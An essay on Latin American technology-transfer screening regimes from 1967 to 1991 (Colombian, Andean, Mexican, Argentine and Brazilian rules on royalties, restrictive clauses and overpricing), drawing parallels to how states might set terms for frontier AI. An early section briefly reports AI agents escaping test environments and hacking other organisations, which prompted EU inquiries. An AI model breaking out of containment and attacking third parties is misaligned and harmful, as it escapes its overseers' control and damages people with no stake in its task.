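# Conditions on foreign technology: Latin American investment codes and frontier AI

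## What it means to put conditions on foreign technology

A conditional access rule lets a foreign technology, or the company behind it, into a market only if the supplier or the buyer meets stated terms. From about 1967 to 1991, several Latin American governments applied such rules to most of what their industries licensed from abroad. Firms had to submit their contracts with foreign suppliers to officials, who could change or refuse them. Countries that import artificial intelligence (AI) now face a related choice. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States, build the most capable systems, and governments elsewhere want to know what those systems do and on what terms their own people will use them.

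In 1970 a drug maker in Bogotá could sign a licence to produce a medicine under a foreign company's patent, but it needed government approval to pay the owner in dollars. Article 102 of *Decreto 444 de 1967* (1967), Colombia's exchange-control law, barred anyone from sending foreign currency abroad for royalties, patents or trademarks until the development ministry had approved the contract. The article's stated purpose was to stop owners from using inflated royalties to move capital out of the country illegally. A royalty committee judged the contracts. The Superintendency of Industry and Commerce, which also handled patents, served as the committee's technical secretariat under the Government of Colombia's *Decreto 2974 de 1968* (1968).

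By mid-October 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies whose AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations that summer. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported the inquiry. The Commission asked for information on security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models, according to remarks by its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, quoted in *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). In early December officials were still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal proceedings could open within weeks and lead to fines of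 up to 3% of yearly sales.

Both governments had something the foreign company wanted. The Colombian government controlled the dollars, and the Commission controls the legal terms of a very large market. But Colombian officials acted on the local buyer before any money moved, while the Commission acted on the suppliers months after the incidents, when Europeans were already using both companies' products.

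### The terms a state can set

An importing state is a country whose firms and public bodies use a technology that a foreign company develops and controls. The exporting state is the country where that company is based. Its law also binds the company, and sometimes conflicts with the importing state's law. A technology contract is an agreement to license patents, trademarks or know-how, or to supply technical assistance, for payment.

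The mildest condition on such a contract is disclosure. The supplier or the buyer must give the state information they would otherwise keep private, such as the text of the licence, the price of an imported ingredient or the results of a safety test. A stricter condition is approval by a screening agency, the public body that registers technology contracts and may approve, change or reject them. In Latin America the agencies used this power mainly against high royalties and against restrictive clauses, which limit what the buyer may do. Such a clause might forbid the buyer to export the product or require it to buy its materials from the licensor (a tie-in).

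A capability term requires local skill, ownership or production, which paperwork alone cannot supply. The Andean countries, for instance, required foreign companies to sell a growing share of their subsidiaries to local investors. A clerk can check a contract for an export ban in an afternoon, but it takes years to find out whether a country's engineers have learned anything, and people will argue about the answer.

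Approval and capability terms both depend on disclosure, and disclosing the contract alone may not be enough. Companies under common ownership can set the prices they charge each other (transfer pricing) to move profit between countries without changing the royalty rate. Drug companies in Colombia did this on a large scale, which is one reason a committee that first read licences later asked about the price of chemicals.

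### Why Latin American governments wanted a say

For roughly three decades after the Second World War, the larger Latin American economies followed a policy of import substitution, putting high tariffs and other barriers on foreign manufactures so that factories at home would make the goods instead. The new factories ran on foreign machines, materials and formulas. In 1968 these industrial inputs made up two thirds of Colombia's import bill, according to *Policies relating to technology of the countries of the Andean Pact* (1971). The board of the Andean Pact, a trade bloc of Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru, wrote that study for the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD). Chile imported about 80% of its capital goods by value in the early 1960s, compared with 28% for Argentina. Many of the protected factories also belonged to foreigners. The board remarked,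 somewhat sarcastically, that the argument for protecting infant industries was now being used to protect General Motors and Mitsubishi.

According to dependency theory, a school of Latin American social science that grew up in the 1960s, poor countries stayed poor because of the terms on which they traded with rich ones and took in their capital, and more of the same trade would not cure it. The economist Vaitsos (1973) applied the idea to knowledge in *Comercialización de Tecnologia en el Pacto Andino*, arguing that dependence deepens as the gap between countries in their ability to obtain and create knowledge widens. Vaitsos estimated that direct investment supplied less than 20% of the money that foreign manufacturers used in several Latin American countries, with local savings and loans covering much of the rest. Imported technology made up most of the know-how in several branches of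 industry and all of it in some. By these estimates, the countries depended more on foreign technology than on foreign capital, so a government that monitored only capital would miss the larger dependence.

The board added an argument about price that does not rely on dependency theory. A company that already owns a technology usually spends no more than tens of thousands of dollars adapting it for another buyer, while the buyer might spend millions developing a substitute. Any price between those figures leaves both sides better off than no deal, so bargaining power determines the price within that range. The buyer bargains badly because judging a technology requires much of the knowledge that is for sale. The seller also tends to bundle know-how with machines, ingredients and capital, so no part of the package faces competition on its own. When the buyer is the seller's own subsidiary,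 nobody bargains for the importing country.

From this the board concluded that governments had to step in, since a government can close a market and a private firm seldom can. The board was defending its own policy, and much of its evidence came from Vaitsos, who had advised Colombia's planning department and spent time on its royalty committee, so the two are barely independent sources. Still, the price argument can be judged on its logic, and later writers describe the decade's worries in much the same way. In *International Technology Transfer Regimes in Latin America*, a comparison of eight countries published in 2024 by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, Correa, Beneke and colleagues list hidden costs, restrictive clauses and the suspicion that licensees were getting second-best technology.

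### From 1967 to 1991

Colombia's decree dates from March 1967, and the royalty committee was judging contracts before the end of that year. Brazil's patent office, INPI, traces the registration of technology agreements there to an earlier law, from 1962. Chile also had a royalty committee by 1970. These early bodies were concerned mostly with foreign exchange.

The Andean countries then wrote a common code with wider aims, the Andean Community's *Decision No. 24*, which passed on 31 December 1970 and took effect on 30 June 1971. It covered foreign investment, patents, trademarks and licences, and required every member to run a screening agency, which Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru had never had. Other governments in the region soon passed their own laws. Mexico's Congress approved a registry law in December 1972, under which officials weighed a contract's effect on the balance of payments, jobs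 and the country's own technological capability.

Argentina passed somewhat different laws in 1971, 1974 and August 1977. Brazil assigned registration to INPI, founded in 1970, whose president signed the main set of rules, Normative Act 15, on 11 September 1975. Firms had a reason to comply because registration made it legal to send royalties abroad and could also make them tax-deductible. By the end of the decade, officials from other regions were visiting the registries. Bautista, Carpio and colleagues, all members of the Philippine Technology Transfer Board, toured those of Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico, Spain and South Korea to compare them with their own, as described in *A Comparative Study of the Technology Transfer Registries of Selected Countries* (1980). The United Nations tried to agree a worldwide code of conduct on the same themes, but its 1985 draft never became law.

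Governments removed most of these controls between 1987 and 1991. The Andean countries replaced Decision 24 with a milder code in 1987, and a Colombian law repealed the 1967 approval rule the following year. By its own account, INPI began loosening its controls in 1990. In 1991 a Brazilian law removed the bar on subsidiaries paying their parent companies for technology, and Mexico repealed its technology-transfer statute. In Colombia, *Decreto 2561 de 1991* (1991) still barred firms from paying royalties on contracts that failed to gain registration.

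### How frontier AI reaches a buyer

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. To train a model, engineers run an enormous body of text through a neural network. A program repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of text. This uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, finish long tasks and refuse dangerous requests.

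A trained AI model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized disk. Developers of the strongest models therefore guard the file and sell remote access. Customers use an app or connect their own software through a programming interface. The model runs in a data centre and returns answers, but customers never hold a copy of it. The developer can log their requests, put filters around the model, replace it with a new version or close their accounts.

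Some customers use a model through a cloud company that hosts it for the developer, perhaps in a data centre inside the importing state. In that case the weights are stored in the country, but the customer still receives only the model's answers. By contrast, the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. A firm can run the model on its own machines and retrain it, even to stop it refusing requests. Thousands of people have already copied the file, so neither the developer nor customs officials can recall it.

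The Bogotá drug maker could learn more from its licence than a firm can from remote access to an AI model. The licence came with formulas and manuals, and often technicians, and the firm's chemists kept what they had learned when the contract ran out, whatever the secrecy clause required. A firm that rents a model through an interface learns to use it but learns very little about how to make one. Vaitsos objected to the phrase "technology transfer" because companies sell technology as they sell copper. Even "sale" is too strong a word for remote access, since the firm only rents the use of the model.

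The board's price argument applies only partly to frontier AI. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, which fits the argument, but every answer uses chips and electricity, so serving each additional customer costs money. The buyer's difficulty in judging the technology is a closer match. A health ministry cannot learn from a sales document how a model will behave with a million patients, and the developer may not know either.

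### What importing states ask of developers, and why

The most common request is for safety information, meaning a developer's records of its risk assessments, tests, safeguards, security and incidents. The Commission's letters to OpenAI and Anthropic are examples. This disclosure term resembles the old duty to file a contract, but a filed contract is the deal itself, apart from any side agreement, whereas a safety record is the developer's own account of its product.

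Evaluation access gives an outsider permission and the technical means to test a model, and so to check that account. It ranges from ordinary queries that any customer could send to inspection of the model's internals. A demand for the weights goes further, and what the state gains depends on how it uses them. A regulator that keeps them in a sealed facility for testing gains information. If a government runs the model for its own ministries, the demand works as a capability term, because the government gains some independence from the supplier, at least until a better model comes out.

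The Latin American regimes sought fair prices and independence, not safety. Officials asked what a licence cost in royalties and foreign exchange and whether it restricted the buyer, but they had little reason to ask whether the technology might hurt somebody. Argentina's 1977 law came nearest to addressing safety. Bautista and colleagues found that its grounds for refusing a contract included freeing the licensor from liability for defects and supplying technology that the authority judged harmful to the country. The other grounds concerned royalty ceilings and commercial restrictions.

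The difference affects what counts as success. An overpriced licence took money from the firm that signed it, its customers and the national reserves, and a committee could add up the savings at the end of the year. When an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the victim may be in a third country and have no contract with the developer, and nobody can count the break-ins that a good rule prevented.

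A measure that worked in Bogotá may not work in Brussels. For each part of the older regimes, one has to ask whether it worked, why or why not, and whether that reason holds for AI. The last question is usually the hardest. Colombia's committee brought royalties down, and it could do so because no licensor received dollars without its consent. If that was the reason, the lesson for AI depends on whether an importing state controls anything that a frontier developer wants as much. A state whose citizens can use a foreign model over the internet, or download one, may not have that leverage.

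## Registration and approval: how the Latin American regimes worked

Mexico had gone without exchange controls for more than thirty years, so its government could not withhold dollars as Colombia's did. The registration law that Congress passed in December 1972 instead denied legal effect to any contract the registry had not accepted, so neither party could enforce it before a judge or any other authority. According to *Transfers of Technology in Mexico* (Brill 1974), the tax office would also refuse to let the licensee deduct payments under such a contract.

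Registration in Brazil, which made remittance and tax relief possible, required acceptance by INPI and then by the central bank. Kaufman's *Propiedad industrial e intelectual y desarrollo tecnológico* explains that registration also served as proof that someone was using the patent or trademark in Brazil. This mattered because owners could lose a patent they left unused.

The local firm had to register the contract, but much of the penalty for not registering fell on the foreign supplier. If a Mexican manufacturer's contract was unregistered, the supplier could not sue for its royalty, even though the manufacturer still had its drawings. This is presumably why the law also let foreign suppliers apply for registration themselves.

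### Filing and waiting

Brill, a partner in a Mexico City law firm, described Mexico's procedure from the applicant's side. *Mexican Law of Technology Transfer and Its Impact on the National Economy* (Aguilar 1974), by the registry's director, printed the whole law and explained how officials applied it.

In Mexico, a firm had to file any document through which it obtained a patent or trademark licence, technical information, engineering plans, technical assistance or management services. This included contracts between two Mexican companies and contracts that involved no payment. If the firm filed within 60 days of signing, registration took effect from the date of signature; if it filed later, the contract was valid only from the filing date. The Ministry of Industry and Commerce then had 90 days to decide, and had to register the contract if it missed the deadline. A firm that was refused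 registration had eight days to ask for reconsideration. If the ministry did not answer within 45 days, the request was decided in the firm's favour. If refused again, the firm could take a constitutional complaint to a federal court.

Officials counted in working days, so the whole process could take six or seven months, according to Brill. Firms had to file existing contracts for information within 90 days of the law taking effect, and had two years to make them comply.

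The law exempted technicians who came to install machinery, manuals supplied with a machine at no later charge, some emergency repairs, and assembly plants that produced for export. It covered licences but not outright sales, so a company could still sell a patent at any price. Brill advised readers to include the cost of installation in the price of the equipment. This was sound legal advice, but it worked against the policy, since the law gave sellers a reason to bundle know-how with machines.

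### The tests in Decision 24

In the preamble to Decision 24, the Andean governments said they wanted more bargaining power against other states, international bodies and the companies that supplied capital and technology. The Spanish text is the Acuerdo de Cartagena's *Régimen Común de Tratamiento a los Capitales Extranjeros*, and the annex to the board's study for UNCTAD has the articles on technology in English.

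Under Article 18, every agreement on imported technology, patents or trademarks went to the national screening agency, which had to judge the technology's contribution from its likely benefits, the price of the goods made with it, or some other specific measure. This was the most ambitious test in the code and the hardest to apply. By the board's own account, the committees in Colombia and Chile did not look for alternative suppliers before ruling on a contract and had little means of assessing a technology's wider effects. Article 22 was meant to fix this by requiring national authorities to survey the world's available technologies continuously, industry by industry.

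Article 19 made the estimate a little easier by setting the minimum content of a contract. The parties had to state how the technology would be transferred, the value of each element, and how long the agreement would last. They could not list a single fee for "technology", because the agency wanted separate figures for the manuals, factory specifications and expert visits so that it could question each one.

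Article 20 listed clauses that no member could authorise in a technology or patent agreement:

- a duty to buy equipment, materials or other technology from a particular source, or to employ the supplier's staff permanently;
- a right for the supplier to fix the selling price of the product;
- limits on how much, or what, the buyer produced;
- a ban on competing technologies;
- an option for the supplier to buy the firm;
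- a duty to hand over the buyer's own inventions and improvements;
- royalties on patents that nobody was using;
- any other clause with an equivalent effect.

The article treated export bans separately and was stricter about those that affected trade within the Andean market. Article 25 set similar rules for trademark licences.

The board defended the list by arguing that such clauses broke antitrust law in the licensors' own countries, which did not in practice protect buyers abroad. This overstated how similar American and Andean law were. Barnes (1979), in *Technology Transfer Rules in Latin America*, found that both condemned price-fixing and generally condemned tie-ins. But American law allowed a licensor to claim a non-exclusive right to the licensee's improvements, and to limit territory or output within reason. American companies could also keep their agreements private unless a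 dispute brought them before a court, whereas an Andean firm had to show its contract to an official before relying on it.

Under Article 21 a supplier could earn royalties for know-how but could not count know-how as capital. Otherwise, a foreign parent company could value its formulas at $500,000 and enter them in its subsidiary's books as an investment without bringing in any money. The subsidiary could then deduct depreciation on the formulas from its taxable profit, the parent could later claim a larger sum as capital to take home, and the subsidiary might also be paying a royalty on the same formulas. In a locally owned firm, the supplier could take shares in exchange for know-how and own part of the company without investing anything. The article also barred a subsidiary from paying royalties to its parent, or to another subsidiary of the same parent, and from deducting them for tax.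 The board reasoned that the value of the know-how should show up as profit in the country where the subsidiary used it, and be taxable there.

Article 51 barred any clause that took disputes away from the courts of the importing country. It also stopped a foreign government from taking over its investor's legal rights, as a government might after paying an insurance claim.

### One licence through the screen

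In an invented example, a Peruvian-owned paint maker in Lima signs a licence with a foreign chemical company. The licence requires it to pay a royalty of 5% of sales, buy all its resin from the licensor, and sell only in Peru. Its sales are $1 million a year, so the royalty is $50,000. It pays the licensor $300,000 for resin that would cost $200,000 on the world market.

The agency would first reject the export ban. No agency could ever accept a ban on sales to other Andean countries. An agency could accept a limit on exports outside the region, but only in exceptional cases that it had defined. Even then, the licensor could not stop the firm from exporting similar paint made with a different recipe.

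The resin clause falls under Article 20(a). There was an exception for tied materials sold at world prices, but this resin costs 50% more than the world price. If the licensor cut the price to $200,000, the clause might survive, but the licensor would have much less reason to want it. The licensor might instead drop the clause and write a quality standard that only its own resin could meet. The board knew about this tactic, and the ban on clauses of "equivalent effect" covered it. To use that ban, however, the agency needed someone who knew enough about resin to recognise that the standard had the same effect as the clause.

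The articles on technology set no maximum royalty rate, so the royalty would not fall automatically. The firm would have to split the 5% among the patent, the formulas and the technicians' visits, and the agency would weigh the total against its estimate of the benefits and might well ask for less. The $100,000 overcharge on the resin is twice the royalty, and together they take 15% of sales. An agency that cut the royalty from 5% to 3% but missed the resin overcharge would save the firm $20,000 and leave it paying the other $130,000.

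The board pointed out another drawback of basing royalties on sales. A high tariff lets the firm charge more for its paint, which raises the licensor's royalty even though the know-how is the same.

If the chemical company owned the paint maker, Article 21 would cut the royalty to zero. The agency could still strike out the resin and export clauses, but the parent company would not need a contract to tell its subsidiary where to buy and sell.

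### Mexico's fourteen grounds

Mexico's 1972 law listed fourteen grounds for refusing a contract. Officials could waive eight of them, including excessive price, if the technology was of special interest to the country. They had to refuse a contract if the technology was already freely available in Mexico, or if the contract limited the recipient's research or exports, required it to hand over improvements to the supplier, ran for more than ten years or sent disputes to foreign courts. Brill read this last ground as leaving room for international arbitration.

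The price test was as open-ended as Article 18 of Decision 24. A contract failed if the payment was out of proportion to the technology or placed an unjustified burden on the economy. Aguilar wrote that no general rule could set the right payment, and described comparing each case with royalties in the same industry, royalties abroad, and the companies' earlier licences. But officials seem to have wanted a starting figure. Brill reported an unofficial ceiling of 3% of the licensee's total sales, with higher rates for unusual technology but none above 6% by early 1974. The paint maker's 5% would have needed a good argument at that date. Officials cited price in 225 of the first 274 refusals, more often than any other ground.

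The registry's officials were firmer about the form of payment. They objected in principle to continuing royalties for formulas and drawings that a firm could absorb at once. They normally refused minimum royalties, which a licensee owes even when sales are poor. If a licensor insisted on a minimum, they asked for a maximum too. For trademarks, they limited the fee to around 1% of sales and allowed none if the licensor wholly owned the licensee.

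A 1982 statute replaced the 1972 law. It kept the registration and approval requirements and extended them to computer programs, which the older law had left out along with other copyrighted works.

### Argentina's changing gate

Argentina followed its 1971 law with a strict one in 1974 that was hardest on foreign-owned firms. According to Barnes, it barred trademark royalties between a local company and its foreign owner and required the company to justify any other payment to the owner every year. The 1977 law let officials approve contracts between a local company and its foreign owner if the terms resembled those between independent companies. A September 1978 amendment allowed fixed payments for technical services from abroad, repairs, emergencies and staff training.

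Argentina's Law 22.426 of 1981 required approval only for technology contracts between a local company and the foreign owner that controlled it. Other firms only had to file their contracts for information. If a firm skipped the procedure, its contract was still valid, but it could not deduct the payments from its taxable income.

Even so, the 1981 law kept official scrutiny for contracts between affiliated firms, where the buyer has no reason to bargain, so it was not simply a weaker version of the 1974 law. It left independent firms to negotiate their own terms. Anyone who thought, as the Andean board did, that independent firms also bargained badly would have found this inadequate.

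### Brazil's five contracts

INPI's Normative Act 15 sorted technology contracts into five types:

1. a licence to use a patent;
2. a licence to use a trademark;
3. the supply of industrial technology, meaning know-how without patent protection in Brazil;
4. technical and industrial cooperation, mainly engineering for machines and other capital goods made to order;
5. specialised technical services, such as studies, plans and projects.

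Each type had its own conditions and needed a separate contract, although a patent licence also had to include the technical information needed to use the patent. Separate contracts helped officials see what each element cost, but they made some ordinary business awkward, such as franchising, which combines a trademark, manuals and training. In 1990 the head of INPI's contracts division blamed the rule for the lack of franchising in Brazil. Kaufman replied that INPI had written the rule itself.

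Brazil had a published scale of limits on price, which Mexico and the Andean code lacked. In 1958 the finance minister capped the payments a licensee could deduct for tax at 1% to 5% of gross sales, depending on the product. The central bank later interpreted the 1962 profit remittance law as applying the same limits to payments abroad. In *Limitations on Marketing Foreign Technology in Brazil*, Nattier, the American counsel of a chemical company, treated the scale as a ceiling for all purposes. But Matos (2017), in *O Contrato de Know-How e a Transferência de Tecnologia*, points out that no statute set a percentage limit on remittances. A Brazilian firm under the licensor's control could not send it patent or trademark royalties. The firm could pay the licensor for technical assistance for five years, but without a tax deduction.

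Normative Act 15 reduced the royalty base as well as the rate. The licensee now paid royalties on net sales, after subtracting taxes, freight and other costs, including materials imported from the licensor. In the paint example, the top rate of 5% would apply to at most $700,000, for a royalty of $35,000. This stopped the licensor from earning a royalty on its own resin, but it did little to discourage overcharging, because each extra dollar charged for resin reduced the royalty by only five cents. Preventing overcharging was left to the separate ban on tie-ins.

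Payment normally started only once the factory was producing. A licensor could charge for the initial documents, but only as an advance on later royalties. Nattier objected that companies prepare these engineering packages for each customer at great direct cost, and that nearly every other country, including socialist ones, let them charge separately. He had clients' interests in mind, but the objection has force. Mexican officials preferred a single payment for such material because they worried about firms paying every year for something they already knew. Brazil insisted on recurring payments because it wanted payment to follow production.

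The rules on restrictive clauses were closer to each other than the rules on price:

| May the contract include... | Decision 24 | Mexico, 1972 law | Brazil, Normative Act 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a duty to buy inputs from the licensor? | Exceptionally, at world prices | Not if others offer better terms, unless officials waive the rule | No, though Barnes reports that the ban was not absolute |
| a ban on exports? | Never within the Andean market; exceptionally outside it | Not a total ban; limits possible where others hold exclusive rights | No |
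| a duty to give improvements to the licensor? | No | Only a reciprocal exchange | The licensee owns them but may share them |
| a selling price set by the licensor? | No | Only with a waiver | No express rule; INPI could object |
| a ban on using know-how after expiry? | No express rule in Article 20 | No | Only for a "reasonable" time after the last delivery |

### What officials saw, and what they did not

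A registry's files held mainly commercial information. Officials in Lima or Mexico City could read a contract's royalty, duration, list of services, and clauses on exports and supplies, but they did not usually receive the technical information itself, such as a paint formula. The contract might require the licensor to deliver the formula to the licensee, and the licensee to keep it secret.

Mexican officials sometimes needed technical knowledge because they had to refuse technology that was freely available in the country. The registry employed engineers for this and could consult the national science council. Its staff were legally required to keep technical information secret, and the public could not see the files. Brill listed disagreements over whether a local technology was the same as the imported one among the most common reasons for appeal, but in Aguilar's count only three of the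 274 refusals rested on this ground. Either way, officials found it far easier to object to a price than to a technology.

Brazil regulated the technical side more closely. A know-how contract had to list the data and technical information that the supplier would hand over, and the supplier had to provide everything the buyer needed to master the technology, including later improvements. The buyer had to show INPI that it had the staff and organisation to use the material, and provide a timetable for absorbing it and training people. INPI could check progress at any time during the contract. For technology from abroad, the parties also had to show that it suited government policy and that Brazil could not already supply it.

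INPI later began scrutinising deals earlier. From 1978 most firms had to consult it before concluding a deal and submit the draft in Portuguese and the foreign language in parallel columns, according to *Propiedad industrial e intelectual y desarrollo tecnológico*. Licences for computer technology also needed approval from the Special Informatics Secretariat. In 1983 INPI told firms seeking patent licences to justify their choice of supplier by comparing it with alternatives found in its patent files, a search the Andean committees had failed to make. INPI eased the requirement in 1985 and dropped it in 1987, by which time many firms were automatically receiving patent documents in their field.

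Even in Brazil, the full set of drawings and formulas went to the buyer. INPI checked that the contract required delivery and that the buyer had a plan for learning. It did not take custody of the technology or test it, and it had no reason to under the rules.

### Know-how for good

INPI's most distinctive idea was that a firm acquires know-how permanently. A patent is a right that the state grants, so its owner can license it for a limited time. Unpatented know-how is only knowledge, which in INPI's view a supplier could sell but not rent out. Under Normative Act 15, the contract lasted only as long as the buyer needed to master the technology, and the buyer then kept what it had learned.

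In 2017, long after the repeal of Normative Act 15, INPI still held that know-how could not be licensed. According to Matos, it refused clauses that required the buyer to return documents or stop using the technology when the contract ended. It normally registered know-how contracts for five years, with one extension of up to five more if the parties could justify it. INPI had borrowed this limit from a tax rule, and no law applied it to know-how. Matos finds the doctrine defensible because Brazilian statutes list what an owner can license, such as patents, trademarks, software and plant varieties, and know-how is not included. European Union rules treat know-how as an intellectual property right, so it can be licensed there.

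Mexico reached nearly the same result without the theory. Its officials treated a duty to return unpatented information as a limit on production, which the law forbade. They cited this ground in 107 of the first 274 refusals, mostly because a contract barred the licensee from using the information after the contract ended.

Without such a rule, the buyer might have to renew the licence indefinitely or close a working production line. Licensors worried about disclosure, because a trade secret loses its legal protection everywhere once it lawfully becomes public anywhere. Nattier feared that Normative Act 15 could be read as freeing a Brazilian licensee to publish unpatented information when the related patent expired, though he thought a reasonable secrecy period was probably still negotiable for know-how licensed without a patent. In 2014 the Brazilian Intellectual Property Association complained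 more broadly that the doctrine drove away foreign partners who were afraid of losing control of their technology.

The complaint is more persuasive for the 1970s than for later decades, because Brazil then required licensors to transfer know-how permanently while also capping royalties. A company that must give up know-how for good will normally ask for more money than one that expects to get it back. Under the cap, a licensor that found the price too low could only stay away or offer something less valuable. Nattier warned that companies might do so, but he gave no count of those that did.

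## What disclosure showed and what bargaining changed

A textile firm in Lima that wants a foreign dyeing process cannot judge it without learning how it works, and once the firm knows that, it has no reason to pay. The American economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem, now called Arrow's paradox, in 1962. It was behind the Andean board's view, in its study for UNCTAD, that buyers of technology bargain badly because they need "information about information", which may be the very thing on sale.

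Sellers partly get round the paradox by showing customers a working factory or a product sample. Customers can then tell that the process works, but not how much of the fee pays for things any competent engineer knows, or whether another company would sell the same process for less.

### A price with no right answer

If adapting the dyeing process would cost its owner $30,000 and inventing a substitute would cost the Lima firm $3 million, both would gain from a fee of either $100,000 or $2.5 million. The board concluded that nobody could call one price in such a range more appropriate than another.

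This meant screening agencies had to decide whether a payment was excessive without a correct payment to compare it with. Argentina's 1977 law addressed the problem by setting numerical thresholds. According to the *Review of Systems for Regulating Technology Inflows in Selected Developing Countries* (1981), by the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), Argentine officials could presume that a royalty was out of proportion if it exceeded 5% of net sales, 2% in the motor industry, or 1% for a trademark licence that came without technology. The parties then had to prove otherwise.

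A second supplier lowers the top of the range. If another company would license a similar process for $400,000, the Lima firm has no reason to pay the first one $2.5 million. Second suppliers often existed for the technology Latin America bought, much of which was fairly old. The board cited research on petrochemicals which found that, by the time poorer countries were buying a process, the original producers did only 1% of the licensing. Rival producers that had followed them did 52%, and engineering firms did the other 47%.

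Buyers do not seem to have made much use of this competition. Under 399 Chilean contracts, the tobacco industry sent all its payments (royalties, profits and purchases of materials) to Britain, and the rubber industry sent nearly all of its payments to the United States. The board blamed buyers who preferred to take one package from one source rather than search for others, and suppliers who had divided the markets among themselves. Its figures cannot separate the two causes, because payments that all go to one country may go to one company or to many. The United States, for example, had many chemical and rubber companies.

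### What 451 contracts contained

Between 1968 and 1971, researchers in the five Andean countries examined 451 technology contracts: 175 from Chile, 140 from Colombia, 89 from Peru, 35 from Bolivia and 12 from Ecuador. The board did not explain how it had chosen them, and the industries differed from country to country, with many drug licences in Peru's sample. The results are therefore better evidence of what licensors commonly asked for than of exact national averages.

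For 409 of the contracts the researchers knew the terms on exports. Four countries supplied exact figures:

| Country | Contracts with known terms | All exports banned | Exports to certain areas only | Exports allowed anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | 35 | 27 | 2 | 6 |
| Colombia | 117 | 90 | 2 | 25 |
| Ecuador | 12 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Peru | 83 | 74 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 247 | 200 | 12 | 35 |

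In these four countries, 81% of the contracts banned exports outright. In Chile, 117 of 162 did (72%), and most of the others limited exports to named countries. Bans were most common among locally owned buyers, appearing in 92% of their contracts, while the five governments were trying to get their firms to sell to one another.

In both Bolivia and Colombia, 77% of the contracts banned exports. The board inferred that a fairly large company in Medellín had hardly more bargaining power against a multinational than a small one in Cochabamba, and that some of the power they lacked had to come from government. A simpler explanation is that licensors sent everyone the same standard form and nobody negotiated that clause. That would still favour a government rule, because a licensor is more likely to rewrite its form for a country than for one customer.

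More than two thirds of the contracts with known terms in the same four countries tied the buyer to the licensor's materials or equipment. Other clauses affected daily management. In Bolivia, 28 of the 35 contracts gave the licensor control over quality, and 22 tied any further know-how the firm needed to the existing deal. Of Peru's 89 contracts, 66 let the licensor control how much the licensee sold. The board remarked that a licensee subject to all these clauses had only one real decision left, which was whether to sign.

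It is harder to say how much harm the clauses did. The board admitted that a firm free to export may not do so, and many of these firms had grown up behind tariffs and had costs too high to compete abroad. A licensor may also charge less for the right to sell in one country than for worldwide rights. The board did not compare royalties in contracts with and without export bans, so its count cannot show whether buyers got a discount for accepting one. On the other hand, a firm that has signed away its right to export for ten years has little reason to learn how to export.

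### The price of the ingredients

An official who finds a tie-in clause knows who sells the inputs but not whether the price is fair. Vaitsos (1971), in *Opciones estratégicas en la comercialización de tecnología*, argued that the real cost of a technology includes any overpayment for the inputs that come with it, and that this often matters more than the royalty. A buyer can be tied to particular inputs even if the contract doesn't mention them, because a factory that assembles one make of car, for example, has to buy that make's components.

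To measure the extra, researchers compared import prices in the Andean countries with prices for the same goods elsewhere. They used prices "free on board", which means at the port of shipment, before freight and insurance. The formula was:

Overpricing (%) = 100 × (price paid by the Andean importer − price in other world markets) ÷ price in other world markets

If a drug factory in Bogotá paid $2.55 for an ingredient that cost $1.00 elsewhere, the overpricing was 155%.

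That happens to be the weighted average the researchers found for foreign-owned drug companies in their Colombian sample. For Colombian-owned companies it was 19%. For each dollar the foreign companies paid in royalties, about six dollars left through overpriced ingredients, and the companies declared about 25 cents of profit. If the committee had cut these royalties by 40%, it would have recovered 40 cents of the $7.25 total.

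Taxes and tariffs help explain why a parent company would choose this route. Take a hypothetical subsidiary that pays 40% tax on its profits and a 10% duty on imported ingredients. Its parent raises the yearly ingredient bill by $100. The subsidiary pays $10 more in duty, its taxable profit falls by $110, and its tax bill falls by $44. The group is $34 better off, before any tax the parent pays at home on the extra $100. If the duty were 70%, the same move would lose the group $2. The board wrote that higher tariffs on inputs appeared to reduce overpricing in practice. But higher tariffs also raise costs for honest importers, so they are a clumsy remedy.

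Overpricing was highest in drugs. In Colombia's rubber industry, foreign-owned firms overpaid by 40% on average, while national firms did not overpay. In smaller samples from the chemical industry, overpricing averaged 20% to 25%. In electronics, where the sampled firms controlled about 90% of the market, it ranged from 6% to 69%. Smaller drug samples in Chile and Peru again showed foreign-owned firms paying considerably more than national ones. Early work in Colombia also found that foreign subsidiaries underpriced the timber, fish and precious metals they exported to their parent companies.

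Later accounts lost these distinctions. In 1981 UNIDO gave 155% as the average for foreign subsidiaries across the Andean countries, although the board had reported it only for a sample from one industry in one country. UNIDO also wrote that the region spent six times as much on materials as on royalties, but the original comparison was between overpricing and royalties at the drug companies in the sample. Readers who find the 155% figure in later work should check which version it is.

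The board itself had serious doubts about the measure, which compares one price with another and leaves out production costs. This works tolerably for standard goods such as natural rubber, common chemicals or electronic components with a type number. For goods that differ from maker to maker, the board thought estimates "extremely difficult and, in practice, probably meaningless". Where a cartel fixes the price everywhere, the world price is already inflated, so the formula shows no overpricing. Using costs instead would require deciding how to divide a company's overheads among countries.

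This last doubt is strongest for drugs. If the cheap seller abroad was copying an ingredient that someone else had spent years developing, part of the price difference was a contribution to research, some of which a country may reasonably pay. But research costs do not easily explain why foreign-owned companies paid so much more than their Colombian competitors, unless the two groups were buying quite different ingredients. The difference between 155% and 19% is therefore more persuasive than either number alone.

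### Colombia's committee

By June 1971, after nearly four years of work, Colombia's royalty committee had ruled on 395 contracts. It approved 334 after negotiating changes and rejected 61, or about 15%. According to the board's study for UNCTAD, the committee cut royalties by about 40%, or $8 million a year, as much as Chile as a whole reported paying for technology. These figures imply that the contracts would have cost Colombia roughly $20 million a year as filed and $12 million as approved.

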